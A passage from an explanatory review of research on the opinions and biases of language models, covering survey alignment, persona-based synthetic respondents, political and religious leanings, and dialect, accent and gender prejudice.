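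The experiment is good evidence against assuming that a model shares the opinions of the country it was built in, but it is weak evidence about whole cultures. It relies on a single question, and Qwen was by far the smallest model. Some countries' answers are also easier to match than others. Chinese answers cluster at the bottom of the scale, so a model that gives low numbers can match them easily, whereas American answers cluster at both ends. Among American men in one age and education group, 37 per cent chose 10, but Bielik, answering as one of them, chose 5 about 90 per cent of the time, which was near the middle of the group but did not reflect the strong views many of its members held.

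### Religion in everyday advice

In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested whether models bring up religion unprompted, which a survey question about God can't show. They collected questions that didn't mention religion, on matters such as grief, marriage and honesty, mostly from real conversations with ChatGPT. They put 150 of these to 27 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another AI model checked the answers and gave full marks for any reference to a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader.

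On average the models scored 0.084 out of 1, equivalent to mentioning religion in about 13 of the 150 answers. Most models were close to this average, though Grok 4.20 mentioned religion noticeably more often. The researchers also asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect an answer to each question to refer to religion. The typical rating was about 3 ("maybe") on a scale from 1 to 5. People who were more religious gave higher ratings, but non-religious people also thought religion had some relevance.

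The low average partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. They started with 343 and kept the 150 with the largest gap between people's expectations and the models' answers. They also asked people to imagine a conversation between "two ordinary people", who might reasonably bring up things a chatbot would leave out. One of the 150 questions was "How old is the universe?", and an answer of 13.8 billion years counted as an omission.

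The marking may also have been stricter than the stated rule. The paper's example of an answer with no religious content recommends talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others. The paper also claims that models mention religion more in abstract discussions than in practical advice, but one passage lists grief among the subjects where religion came up most, and another lists it among those where it came up least.

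Still, the study can detect omissions that OpinionQA cannot. A model could choose the same survey answers as religious Americans and yet never suggest that a daughter worried about her mother talk to her priest or imam. Wingate and colleagues do not interpret such omissions as hostility to religion. Developers may have deliberately chosen a style that leaves religion out to avoid preaching, though that style would still suit some users better than others.

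### The politics of a model's makers

Buyl and colleagues (2026, *npj Artificial Intelligence*) also used answers in the models' own words. They had 19 models describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then analysed how favourably each model portrayed them. Judgements differed systematically between models from different parts of the world, and also between American models from different companies. As Wingate and colleagues note, the researchers concluded that complete neutrality might be impossible.

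Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik (2026) likewise found that models' answers to political questions were strongly associated with the political culture of the country where the models were developed, and that individual models differed greatly. Bladon and Bent's tests using invented disputes also show these differences. Three of the four Chinese developers' models moved in China's favour during post-training, but only Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 clearly favoured China in the end, while Baichuan and GLM ended close to neutral. The fourth model, Yi, moved slightly against China.

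A developer's country is therefore somewhat informative about the average model but a poor guide to any single one. Results also depend on the subject researchers ask about. Two small Qwen models from different generations gave opposite impressions. One took China's side in international disputes, while the other badly misjudged how religious Chinese people are. "The ideology of its creators" is also a loose description, since developers in one country may share laws, languages, annotators and commercial pressures without anyone deciding what views their models should express.

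### A leaning towards kinder answers

Some leanings do not correspond to any particular group. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, studied 406 questions from three large social surveys and an experiment on risky choices. They ordered each question's options from least to most benevolent, had models answer in the role of the real respondents, and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own.

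The researchers give the kindest of N options a value of 1, the next (N − 1)/N, and so on down to 1/N. They then subtract the average value of people's answers from that of the model's. With four options, each step is worth 0.25, so if the model's answers matched people's except that a quarter were one step kinder, the result would be about 0.06. They found averages close to this for two kinds of question, avoiding harm (0.066) and presenting oneself in a good light (0.059), but the average over all six kinds was 0.027.

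The bias is small but consistent. The answers from all 23 models in the detailed results were more self-flattering than people's, and those from all but Grok-4.1-Fast were more averse to harm. GPT-4o-mini had the largest shift on harm, at 0.140, compared with 0.077 for GPT-5.1. On the other kinds of question, many models scored close to or below the human average.

People also make themselves sound better in surveys. The Stanford HAI team mentions this as a known problem with the Pew polls, and if it affects these surveys too, the gap between models and people's actual attitudes may be larger than measured. A model with this bias gives slightly more virtuous answers than whichever group it is supposed to represent, rather than favoring the views of the young or the rich in particular.

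### Does a letter on a multiple-choice form count as an opinion?

Critics argue that many such results come from the format of the test. Models may favor an option because it comes first or because of its letter. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers became almost uniformly random after they corrected for such preferences. This would be a serious problem for OpinionQA, because a model that answers at random scores 0.83 against the 10/20/30/40 group above and will seem to share the opinions of whichever group is most evenly divided. This could explain the base models' resemblance to moderate, low-income Americans.

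The Stanford HAI team repeated its tests with the options in different orders and with differently worded prompts, and its results held up. This makes it unlikely that one particular order produced them, but results from a model that answers almost at random would hold up too. This is less of a concern for text-davinci-003, which gave most of its answers with nearly 100% probability and so cannot have been answering at random.

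Bladon and Bent used a stricter check. They presented each pair of countries in both orders and averaged the results. They also asked both which country had acted more justifiably and which less. A model that favours one country should name it in answer to the first question and its opponent in answer to the second. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios passed this test often enough for the main analysis, though a looser cutoff that kept 75 led to similar conclusions.

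Reading a model's opinions from the probabilities it gives to answer letters can also fail. The base version of Mistral gave the letters A and B a combined probability of 0.04 per cent, so rescaling them to total 100 per cent would make a tiny share of the model's probability look like an opinion. GLM's chat model always began its response with a line break, which made it look as if it was refusing every question. When the researchers supplied the line break, it chose a letter almost every time.

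**Wording and language.** When Bladon and Bent reworded their question in three ways, Qwen and Mistral kept the same leanings, but the strength varied by about 30 per cent. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Switching the questionnaire between Lithuanian and English moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points on the rating scale, about five times the variation between repeated runs in one language. Items that got high ratings in one language mostly got them in the other too. Having GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7 reason longer before answering also clearly shifted their results, while most other models changed less.

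Results also depend on how researchers collect a model's answers. *QSTN* (2025), a software toolkit for giving questionnaires to models, compared eight methods on ten models and found significant differences between the methods. Those that restrict a model to the listed options were generally better at predicting how people had filled in a survey, so they are a sensible choice for simulating a poll. This doesn't show that they also predict what a chatbot would tell a user.

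Leaving out questions that models refuse to answer can distort a comparison if those questions are mainly about the most disputed subjects. Refusals were rare in OpinionQA, as low as 1 to 2 per cent even for models trained to avoid taking sides. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of European values, models answered in their own words and refusal rates varied. To compare the models fairly, the researchers kept only questions that every model had answered. Some models, notably those from DeepSeek, were also inconsistent when asked the same question again.

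Researchers can reduce refusals by rewording questions, but the model then answers a different question from the one people were asked. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) dropped questions about income and health and changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life", leaving 143 questions. The rewording means that people's answers about their own lives are compared with a model's answers about life in general.

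**Free text.** Few users ask a chatbot to choose between A and B. If a user asks about an ageing mother, the chatbot can discuss both options without recommending either. *GYROval* cites a spot check in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 were balanced, but it also cites a study in which models showed stronger cultural leanings when they could answer freely. The multiple-choice format may therefore exaggerate a leaning or hide it.

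Bladon and Bent tested this by letting the seven chat models explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing. In six of the seven, the probabilities leaned the same way as before, and the seventh was near neutral both times. But Qwen's odds in China's favour fell from about 18 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, and its final choices of country were almost evenly split. A reader of those replies would have seen much less bias than the original test suggested. This version still required a final choice, so it differs noticeably from an ordinary conversation.

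### Which findings hold up

The best-supported finding is that most chatbots lean left of centre on political questions. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and found this lean in most models on most tests. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, found a gap between ChatGPT's values and those of the average American. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, took more care to account for the effects of wording. They took 239 policy statements from European voting guides, such as one on free childcare, and wrote each in 72 versions, including negated and reversed ones. They then put each version to the models 30 times. The models generally supported welfare spending and environmental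 protection and opposed restrictions on migration, but had no strong leaning on law and order.

Models from different regions also differ under more than one method, including when they are asked to describe politicians in their own words. Li and colleagues found that models still leaned towards kinder answers when the temperature, the framing or the prompt's language changed, but the study tested only English and Chinese and used only multiple-choice questions. Models seldom mention religion when answering the chosen questions, but it is unclear how often they should.

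The exact scores and small differences between groups are much less reliable. If a model scores 0.82 for one age group and 0.80 for another, asking the questions differently could reverse their order. Results for base models are the least reliable, because these models often do not answer the question. Findings about which groups models missed in 2023 may not apply to current models, which are trained differently and behave differently.

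### What a match reveals about the training data

Even a reliable match between a model's opinions and a group's does not show where the model got them. The Stanford HAI team found that OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled educated, liberal Americans, and noted that this fitted what was known about InstructGPT's annotators, few of whom were old and most of whom had degrees. But the team did not conclude that the annotators were the cause, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the workforce behind the tested models.

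Groups also overlap, so a model whose opinions match those of people with degrees will tend to match other groups with many graduates, even if membership of those groups played no part in its training. A match with Americans over 65 would not prove that older people wrote the training text, because younger people may have described or shared older people's views.

Comparing a model before and after post-training can help show which stage of training produced its opinions, but the results conflict. Bladon and Bent found that national leanings mostly appeared after post-training. Li and colleagues found that post-training made Qwen2.5 more benevolent at four of the five sizes they tested. Rozado found no left-wing leaning in five base models, but called the result inconclusive because their answers were so incoherent.

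Ceron and colleagues examined the training data itself for three families of models whose data is public. They used AI classifiers to sort samples of documents by political leaning. For every right-leaning document, there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning ones in the pretraining collections, and 4.5 and 6.3 in two post-training datasets. Most documents had no clear leaning either way. They then compared the positions in the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly. The correlation was already above 0.9 for the base version of OLMo 3.

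These findings are compatible, because a correlation shows whether a model leans the same way as its data on each issue but does not measure how strongly it leans. A base model with faint leanings could match the pattern in its data almost perfectly, and post-training could then make those leanings much stronger. Ceron and colleagues found that base models' positions were weaker. National loyalties may also come from a different source than views on welfare or migration.

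The correlation is weaker evidence about causes than its size suggests. Each figure is based on only eight issues, and the result for one model, Pythia, was not statistically significant. The positions in the different pretraining collections were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's answers would probably match a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The study classified documents, not authors, so it cannot show whether young people, rich people or some other group wrote the left-leaning pages.

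Stronger evidence requires changing the data and observing what happens to the model. Rozado did this on a small scale by training models further on modest amounts of political text, which moved them to chosen points on the political spectrum. This shows that training data can set a model's politics, but not that web text set ChatGPT's. To test the effect of demographic skew, researchers would have to train the same model on collections of text that differed only in who wrote them, then give each version the same survey.

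## What happens when a model is asked to answer as a member of a group

Users and developers can try to get a group's views from a model through *persona prompting*, which means asking it to answer as a person with stated characteristics, such as a 70-year-old widow who goes to Mass every week. A mismatch between the model's default opinions and those of older churchgoers, for example, would matter less if anyone could get that group's views this way.

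### Why people use personas

One purpose of asking a model to answer as a member of a group is to adapt its answers to the user. If a chatbot knows that a woman asking about her ageing mother is a Catholic in Manila, it can give advice that fits the customs there. Another purpose is to replace or supplement survey respondents. A researcher writes thousands of profiles with the same mix of ages, incomes and regions as the population, gives the model the questionnaire once for each profile, and counts the answers.

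Early results looked promising. In 2023 Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the profiles of real participants in American election surveys. According to *synthetic respondents*, an overview of such studies, the model's vote choices correlated with the participants' at 0.90 to 0.94 across three election years, though the method failed for independents. Simulation is also very cheap; *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) describes generating 5,441 responses in an hour for 70 cents. Recht (2026) noted in *Frontiers in Making up People* that by October 2026 several start-ups were pursuing the idea and researchers had written hundreds of papers on it. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes simulated focus groups for political campaigns.

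Votes are an easy test, however, because a person's vote can usually be guessed from a profile that includes their party. On a wider range of opinions, the Stanford HAI team found that personas did not remove the mismatch between models' answers and the views of particular groups. *Missing the Margins* (2025), a literature review, cites these two studies as an example of researchers reaching opposite conclusions about the same population.

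### Less accurate than the survey average

The broadest recent test, Ratto's *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (2026), asked three leading models questions from ten high-quality surveys of people in the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. The models answered as groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income, or employment, and Ratto compared their answers with those the groups had given in the surveys. The models' answers were less accurate than simply using the survey's average answer for every group.

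Suppose 56 per cent of adults without a degree and 44 per cent of adults with one say an ageing parent should live with the family. The two groups are equally large, so half of all adults say this.

| Group | Survey | Model | Error if everyone gets the average (50%) | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 56% | 70% | 6 points | 14 points |
| Degree | 44% | 36% | 6 points | 8 points |

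The model correctly puts people without degrees higher, but its average error is 11 points, compared with 6 for the simple method. To beat the overall average, a model's answer for a group must be on the correct side of it and less than twice as far from it as the group's true figure. For people without degrees, that means between 50 and 62 per cent. A model can also do worse than the average by getting the overall level wrong. Answers of 66 and 54 per cent would get the difference between the groups exactly right but be 10 points too high for both.

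This baseline has an advantage, since its average is known only after someone runs the survey. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) helps to separate a model's ignorance of overall opinion from its ignorance of how groups differ. It measures a simulation's accuracy by the number of real group members a pollster would have to question to do equally well. When OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, answered for Democrats, Republicans and independents, its answers were as accurate as a poll of 3 group members, while the overall survey result was as accurate as a poll of 11. Across 20 groups in an older survey, the figures were 6 and 36. On an evenly divided question, a poll of 3 people typically misses by about 29 percentage points, a poll of 11 by 15 and a poll of 36 by 8.

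The researchers then showed models the overall result before asking about the parties. The three smallest open models still did worse than if they had repeated that result for each party, but Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen3.8-27B were as accurate as polls of 14 and 20 respondents. So these larger models had some useful information about how the parties differ, though a poll of 20 people gives only a rough estimate.

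Ratto also found lower accuracy for disadvantaged groups: people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities. Surveys are less precise about small groups, which can explain part of such a gap, but people on low incomes are not a small group. The errors don't follow disadvantage alone. In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) found that simulated surveys were especially error-prone for Republicans and for Black adults. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that accuracy fell substantially for less common combinations, such as Black Republicans. They also found that reordering the facts listed about respondents could shift estimates of public opinion by ten points or more.

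No single correction would fix this, because the models in Ratto's study sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

### Flattened groups and exaggerated differences

Models can misrepresent groups by *flattening*, which makes a group's members too alike, or by *exaggeration*, which makes groups too different from one another. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, who showed that models' answers can resemble outsiders' imitations of a group, also found flattening. Models answering their nine questions as members of a group tended to give less varied answers than the members themselves did.

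*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) attributes flattening to the way models produce text. A model given a persona tends to generate the view most commonly associated with that group in its training data, and it overestimates how common the view is. Researchers can make this worse by scoring simulations on how often they match individuals. If a group is split 60/40, a model that always gives the majority answer will match 60 per cent of individual members. A model that reproduces the split at random will match only 52 per cent (0.6² + 0.4²), though it describes the group perfectly. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that, in practice, prompts that improved the match with individuals could worsen the match with the distribution of answers.

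When a model flattens the differences within groups and exaggerates the gap between them, the two errors reinforce each other. Suppose two equally large groups have average support for a policy of 45 and 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 within each group. The variance between the groups is 5², or 25, and the variance within them is 20², or 400, so group membership explains 25/425, or about 6 per cent, of the variation in support. If a model doubles the gap and halves the standard deviation, both variances become 10², or 100, and group membership explains half of the variation.

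Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found distortions of this size. They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys. The table shows the results for one survey, with 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. A value of 1 would match the real respondents.

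| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of differences explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between unrelated subjects | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, the most capable of the three models, had the largest distortions, which gives little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve. But the comparison doesn't prove that more capable models are worse at this, because GPT-6.1 Sol answered all 14 questions in one go, which may have made its answers more uniform.

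*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers nearly unanimous. In Ratto's broader set of questions, however, models exaggerated the differences on some topics and compressed them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. They erased differences in people's reports of access to services and other lived experience, but sharpened differences by education, sex and race on other topics. This may be because the web contains far more commentary on how groups disagree than on who has trouble getting a doctor's appointment.

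### When single answers match but combinations do not

Even a simulation that gets every question right can misdescribe the people who answered. Imagine a survey asking whether families should house ageing parents and whether the state should pay for care homes:

| Agrees with | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Both statements | 10% | 25% |
| Only the statement about families | 40% | 25% |
| Only the statement about the state | 40% | 25% |
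| Neither | 10% | 25% |

In both columns, 50 per cent agree with each statement, so the two match perfectly when compared question by question. But most people see the statements as alternatives, and the model's answers don't reflect this. A government that used the simulation to estimate support for doing both would get two and a half times the real figure.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested for this failure with 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They compared persona prompting on a small model, phi-3, with OpinionGPT, which has a separate version for each group, trained on Reddit posts from that group's members. OpinionGPT came closer to people's answers on individual questions. Persona prompting was marginally better at reproducing how answers to different questions correlated,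 but neither method did this well.

Williams and colleagues calculated these patterns from each group's average answers, so their measure can show whether groups that value family highly also value authority highly, but not how one person's opinions relate to each other. Bang and colleagues studied individuals and found that, across their models and surveys, simulated answers on unrelated subjects were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as those in real samples. Research since the 1960s, which they draw on, shows that most people form opinions issue by issue and that ideological consistency is concentrated among the politically engaged, so a typical simulated voter resembles a party activist more than an ordinary voter for the same party.

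### Whether the model has the views but does not show them

A model may have information about a group even when it answers poorly as a member of that group. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang used models' internal activity, instead of their answers, to estimate how 22 demographic groups had answered survey questions. These estimates were 52 to 66 per cent closer to people's answers than the models' own output was. The method, called a *probe*, usually has to learn from examples what to look for, so some of the improvement may come from the survey answers used to build it. Still, the result suggests that models encode a good deal about groups that persona prompting fails to bring out.

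Other evidence suggests that a persona often has little influence on the answer. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a persona's entire demographic identity moved the answers by less than 2 per cent of their error, and not reliably in the right direction. Race had the weakest effect.

*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested three models by having them answer 16 questions about gender, politics and religion as 100 real people from the World Values Survey. The models gave the person's exact answer only about 30 to 42 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance. One man born in the 1970s, with a mid-level education, had agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. When asked to reason as him, a model answered that he strongly disagreed, because he valued education equally for both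 "despite past societal norms favoring boys".

Yu and colleagues suspect that feedback training fixes some views so firmly that assigning the model a persona can't change them. They also had models generate arguments linked to each of a person's characteristics before answering. This made the answers more varied but no more accurate overall, and on half the questions the arguments all supported the same side regardless of the characteristics. Training a model not to express sexist opinions probably makes it better for most users, but it also makes the model worse at simulating men who hold those opinions.

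### Methods that do better

A common remedy is to give each persona a backstory, so that the model has more than a list of characteristics to work from. Bang and colleagues found that backstories, higher temperatures and instructions to avoid stereotypes all made opinions less rigidly linked, but mainly by adding random noise. Real respondents mostly gave the same answers when asked again ten days later, whereas Qwen personas with these remedies were only 33 to 59 per cent as consistent. When the researchers adjusted the personas to answer more consistently, the gains disappeared.

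Their own method, *latent-predisposition personas*, adds differences that stay with each persona:

1. Each persona gets a random level of political engagement (25 per cent high, 35 per cent medium and 40 per cent low) and random priorities among six values, such as tradition and security.
2. The prompt states where the persona departs from the party line. Highly engaged personas never do, while those with low engagement do so on about four subjects in five.
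3. The program sharpens the model's probabilities, as a low temperature does, so that a persona gives much the same answer each time.
4. It adjusts the totals to match real survey results for each party.

On the 14-question survey, this brought Qwen's correlation between unrelated subjects down to 1.10 times the human level, with answers 95 per cent as consistent as people's. On the researchers' overall measure of how far the correlations were from people's, the method scored 1.68, compared with 2.24 to 2.54 for other personas adjusted to similar consistency and 1.10 between two samples of real people. The method only partly improved GPT-6.1 Sol's results. It also assigns values and departures at random, so it can make a simulated public more realistic but can't show what a particular person thinks.

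Developers can instead train models on survey answers. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports that relatively simple training of this kind made models' answers match those of groups much more closely on three datasets. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, describes improvements on some questions outside the training data, but the gains over predictions based only on people's past answers varied.

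All these improvements depend on survey answers from real people, either to train the model or to correct totals. They extend a survey's results, but become less reliable the more the question or group differs from those that surveys have covered.

### Speaking for people who were not asked

Simulated respondents have reasonable uses. A researcher can try out a questionnaire on them before paying for real interviews, while a confusing question is still easy to rewrite. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) studies ways to combine simulated answers with a small number of real ones. Recht points out that nobody has to talk to voters to forecast an election, since the forecast can be checked against the result. In 14 Senate races in 2026, simulated data missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points and polling averages by 6.4, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic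 "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. Verasight sells surveys, so it has an interest in the comparison, but even by its figures the simulation's error was only 1.9 points larger.

No election result will show whether a model's estimate of opinions about housing an ageing parent is wrong. The method is also most tempting for groups that pollsters struggle to reach, and Kennedy and colleagues found it performs worst for less common groups. Getting the demographic mix right does not solve this. Nvidia published a million synthetic Korean profiles, and Song and Hong (2026) calculated in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* that the share of each group defined by sex, age and province is within 1.81 percentage points of the official register. They stress that this match is necessary but not sufficient, because the answers a model gives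 for each group can still be wrong.

Survey respondents also avoid the hard task of deciding what to talk about. *DOCKET* (2026) tested models on public comments about proposed American regulations, where people raise whatever concerns them. Real commenters concentrated on a few provisions, while models spread their points almost evenly across them all. Telling a model which group to speak for did little to make it raise that group's concerns, and the models' responses agreed most with government and industry.

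The Pew Research Center expects that AI may eventually imitate people's answers more accurately, but says that polling is meant to ask real people. That objection would apply even to a perfect simulation, at least where officials use the results to claim public consent. Until simulations are that accurate, the practical danger is that an agency cites simulated answers from low-income tenants as evidence of what tenants want. The tenants may never learn that a model has answered for them, so they may be unable to object as a user can when a model gives her a stereotyped answer about her mother.

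## Prejudice that opinion questions do not detect

A model can give egalitarian answers to every survey question and still treat people differently by race or sex. A question about Black people and a message from a Black user are different inputs, so training can change the response to one but not the other. Annotators easily spot an insulting generalisation and prefer another answer, but they compare answers to the same prompt, so they never see that one user got better advice than another who asked the same thing in a different dialect.

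### Matched pairs

A *matched-pair test* compares a model's responses to two inputs that differ only in a cue to somebody's group, such as a name, dialect or accent. Linguists used the same method in the 1960s. They had people listen to a speaker say the same phrase in different accents and rate the speaker each time. If the ratings differed, the accent was the likely reason.

Names are the easiest cue to change. When researchers at the University of Washington had three language models rank résumés, the models favoured names associated with white people 85 per cent of the time and names associated with women 11 per cent of the time. They never favoured a Black man's name over a white man's.

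### The 2024 dialect study

The best-known test of dialect is *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later published in a revised form. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". They put each version into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says this tends to be", and compared the probabilities that a model gave to words like "lazy" and "intelligent". They got similar results with unpaired tweets, which are less controlled but more natural.

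The 12 models included versions of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the words it most strongly associated with them included "passionate", "intelligent" and "brilliant". The words it most strongly associated with the writers of the dialect tweets included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". Across the models, the associations with the dialect most resembled the stereotypes that Americans reported in a 1933 study, and were even more negative.

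Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The table shows how favourable the models' top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about African Americans | −0.22 | +1.05 |
| Quotes African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The model's explicit statements (first row) became much kinder, while the change in the second row was not statistically significant, so the gap between them grew from about 0.9 to 2.1. Larger models understood the dialect better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

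Hofmann and colleagues think this happens because developers remove only the racism they recognise. A blocklist, for example, misses a page that mocks Black speech without using a listed word. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research finding that text in the dialect itself makes up only 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of documents in major datasets, and that reward models often score it lower than standard English. A model may therefore learn about the dialect's speakers partly from people who ridicule them. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Hofmann and colleagues did not retrain a model without the mocking text.

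They then asked the models to make decisions. The models linked standard English with jobs such as professor and economist, and the dialect with jobs such as cook and guard. Jobs with a stronger link to the dialect tended to have less prestige, though this explained only 19 per cent of the variation in prestige. In imaginary trials, the only evidence was something the defendant had written:

| Decision | African American English | Standard English |
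|---|---|---|
| Convict rather than acquit | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death rather than life sentence, for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The task was artificial, since no court decides cases on the evidence of an unrelated tweet, so absolute rates such as the 62 per cent conviction rate mean little. The differences between rates are informative, though, because nothing about the alleged crime changed. The conviction gap appeared in every model family tested, and the sentencing gap in all but one.

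### Dialect tests on newer models

African American English and standard American English differ both in prestige and in who usually speaks them, so comparing the two can't show which difference a model responds to. Abdullah and Orji added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to separate the two factors. Dalhousie University's *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes how they wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning and had ten open-weight models judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. From more than 500,000 judgements, they found that models still associate different dialects with different stereotypes.

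The measured bias also depends on how researchers present the texts. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models judged writers of African American English more harshly when they saw a tweet in that dialect beside one in another dialect than when they scored each tweet separately. Employers often compare candidates, so a test that scores people one at a time could underestimate the bias.

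In the same experiments, bias was generally as large or larger when the prompt named the dialect. This seems to contradict the part of the 2024 account in which training removed open prejudice and left only the hidden kind. But naming a dialect is different from asking about a race. Both results could be right if models learned to praise African Americans as a group without learning to treat their dialect as a legitimate variety of English.

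Less dramatic harms appear in products that people already use. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and found that it gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minority dialects of English. Typing errors widened the gap.

Reasoning before answering may reduce some of a model's hidden stereotypes. Researchers often measure these with word-association tests adapted from psychology. Fulgu and Capraro (2024) report in *Surprising gender biases in GPT* that, in one such test, GPT-4 was 250 per cent more likely to associate science with boys than with girls. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting models reason first cut their bias on such tests by up to 91 per cent, though the effect varied with the model and the kind of stereotype.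 Results from a model that answers immediately may therefore not apply to one that reasons first.

### Accents in interviews and advice

Some companies use AI to transcribe job interviews and score the answers (Axios, *AI can't hear everyone equally*, 2025). Transcription errors can lower an applicant's score, but newer models that process sound directly can also respond to the accent itself. Schlosser's *Accent bias* (2026) reports on a University of Washington study that tested this with models from Google and OpenAI. The models scored American and British speakers higher than Chinese and Nigerian speakers in interviews and tests, even though everyone read the same script. A lower mark for pronunciation might be defensible in an English test, but identical answers to an interview question should get the same score.

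A speaker's accent may affect the advice audio models give more than it affects their reviews of job candidates. *VIBE* (2026) tested audio models on recordings of real speakers and measured how much the models' responses changed with the accent. In one collection of 24 speakers, the average bias score was 8.25 when models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. The same pattern appeared in a second collection with different accents.

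Users may not notice such differences. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared replies to speakers with six accents and found that 88 per cent of comparisons were ties on respectfulness, but that the replies differed in helpfulness. A woman with an Eastern European accent who asks about care for her mother might therefore get a polite answer with fewer useful suggestions.

The differences in that study were small, however. An AI judge ranked the reply to the Eastern European accent worst in 52 of 238 sets, compared with about 40 expected under equal treatment. Overall, no accent's results differed significantly from those for mainstream American English. A speaker's sex may matter even less, at least in some tasks. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found that it had relatively little effect on nine models' answers, which depended much more on the language of the question and the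 order of the options.

### Missing female characters

Another kind of test leaves a person's group unstated and records what the model fills in. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen. They collected 23,800 stories across seven animals, four places and several temperatures, and recorded which pronouns each model used for the animal.

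On average, 40.6 per cent of the stories had a male animal and 2.2 per cent had a female one. The rest used "it" or, very rarely, "they", or repeated the animal's name. For comparison, 1,327 people completed almost the same story in an earlier survey. The last column below is calculated from the published figures and leaves out the animals without a gender.

| Writer | No gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
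|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |

The models may be exaggerating a skew in what people write. *'Virtually Absent'* (Nield, 2026) reports that male animals appeared twice as often as female ones in 300 popular children's books, so about a third of the gendered animals were female. The people in the survey are a weaker benchmark, because they were readers of a data journalism site and their story was always set at a river. But counting only the models' stories set at a river raises the female share only to 2.8 per cent.

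Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained models to avoid gender as a safeguard against bias, and argue that this neutrality has largely erased female characters. The table only partly supports them. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often, but when it did assign one, it made the animal female almost as often as people did. GPT-5.1 avoided gender less often than people and still wrote almost no female animals. Neutrality lowers the number of female characters, but it can't explain why "he" is so dominant in the stories that do assign a gender. Researchers would have to compare these models with their base versions to find out whether post-training is the cause.

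### When the asymmetry is reversed

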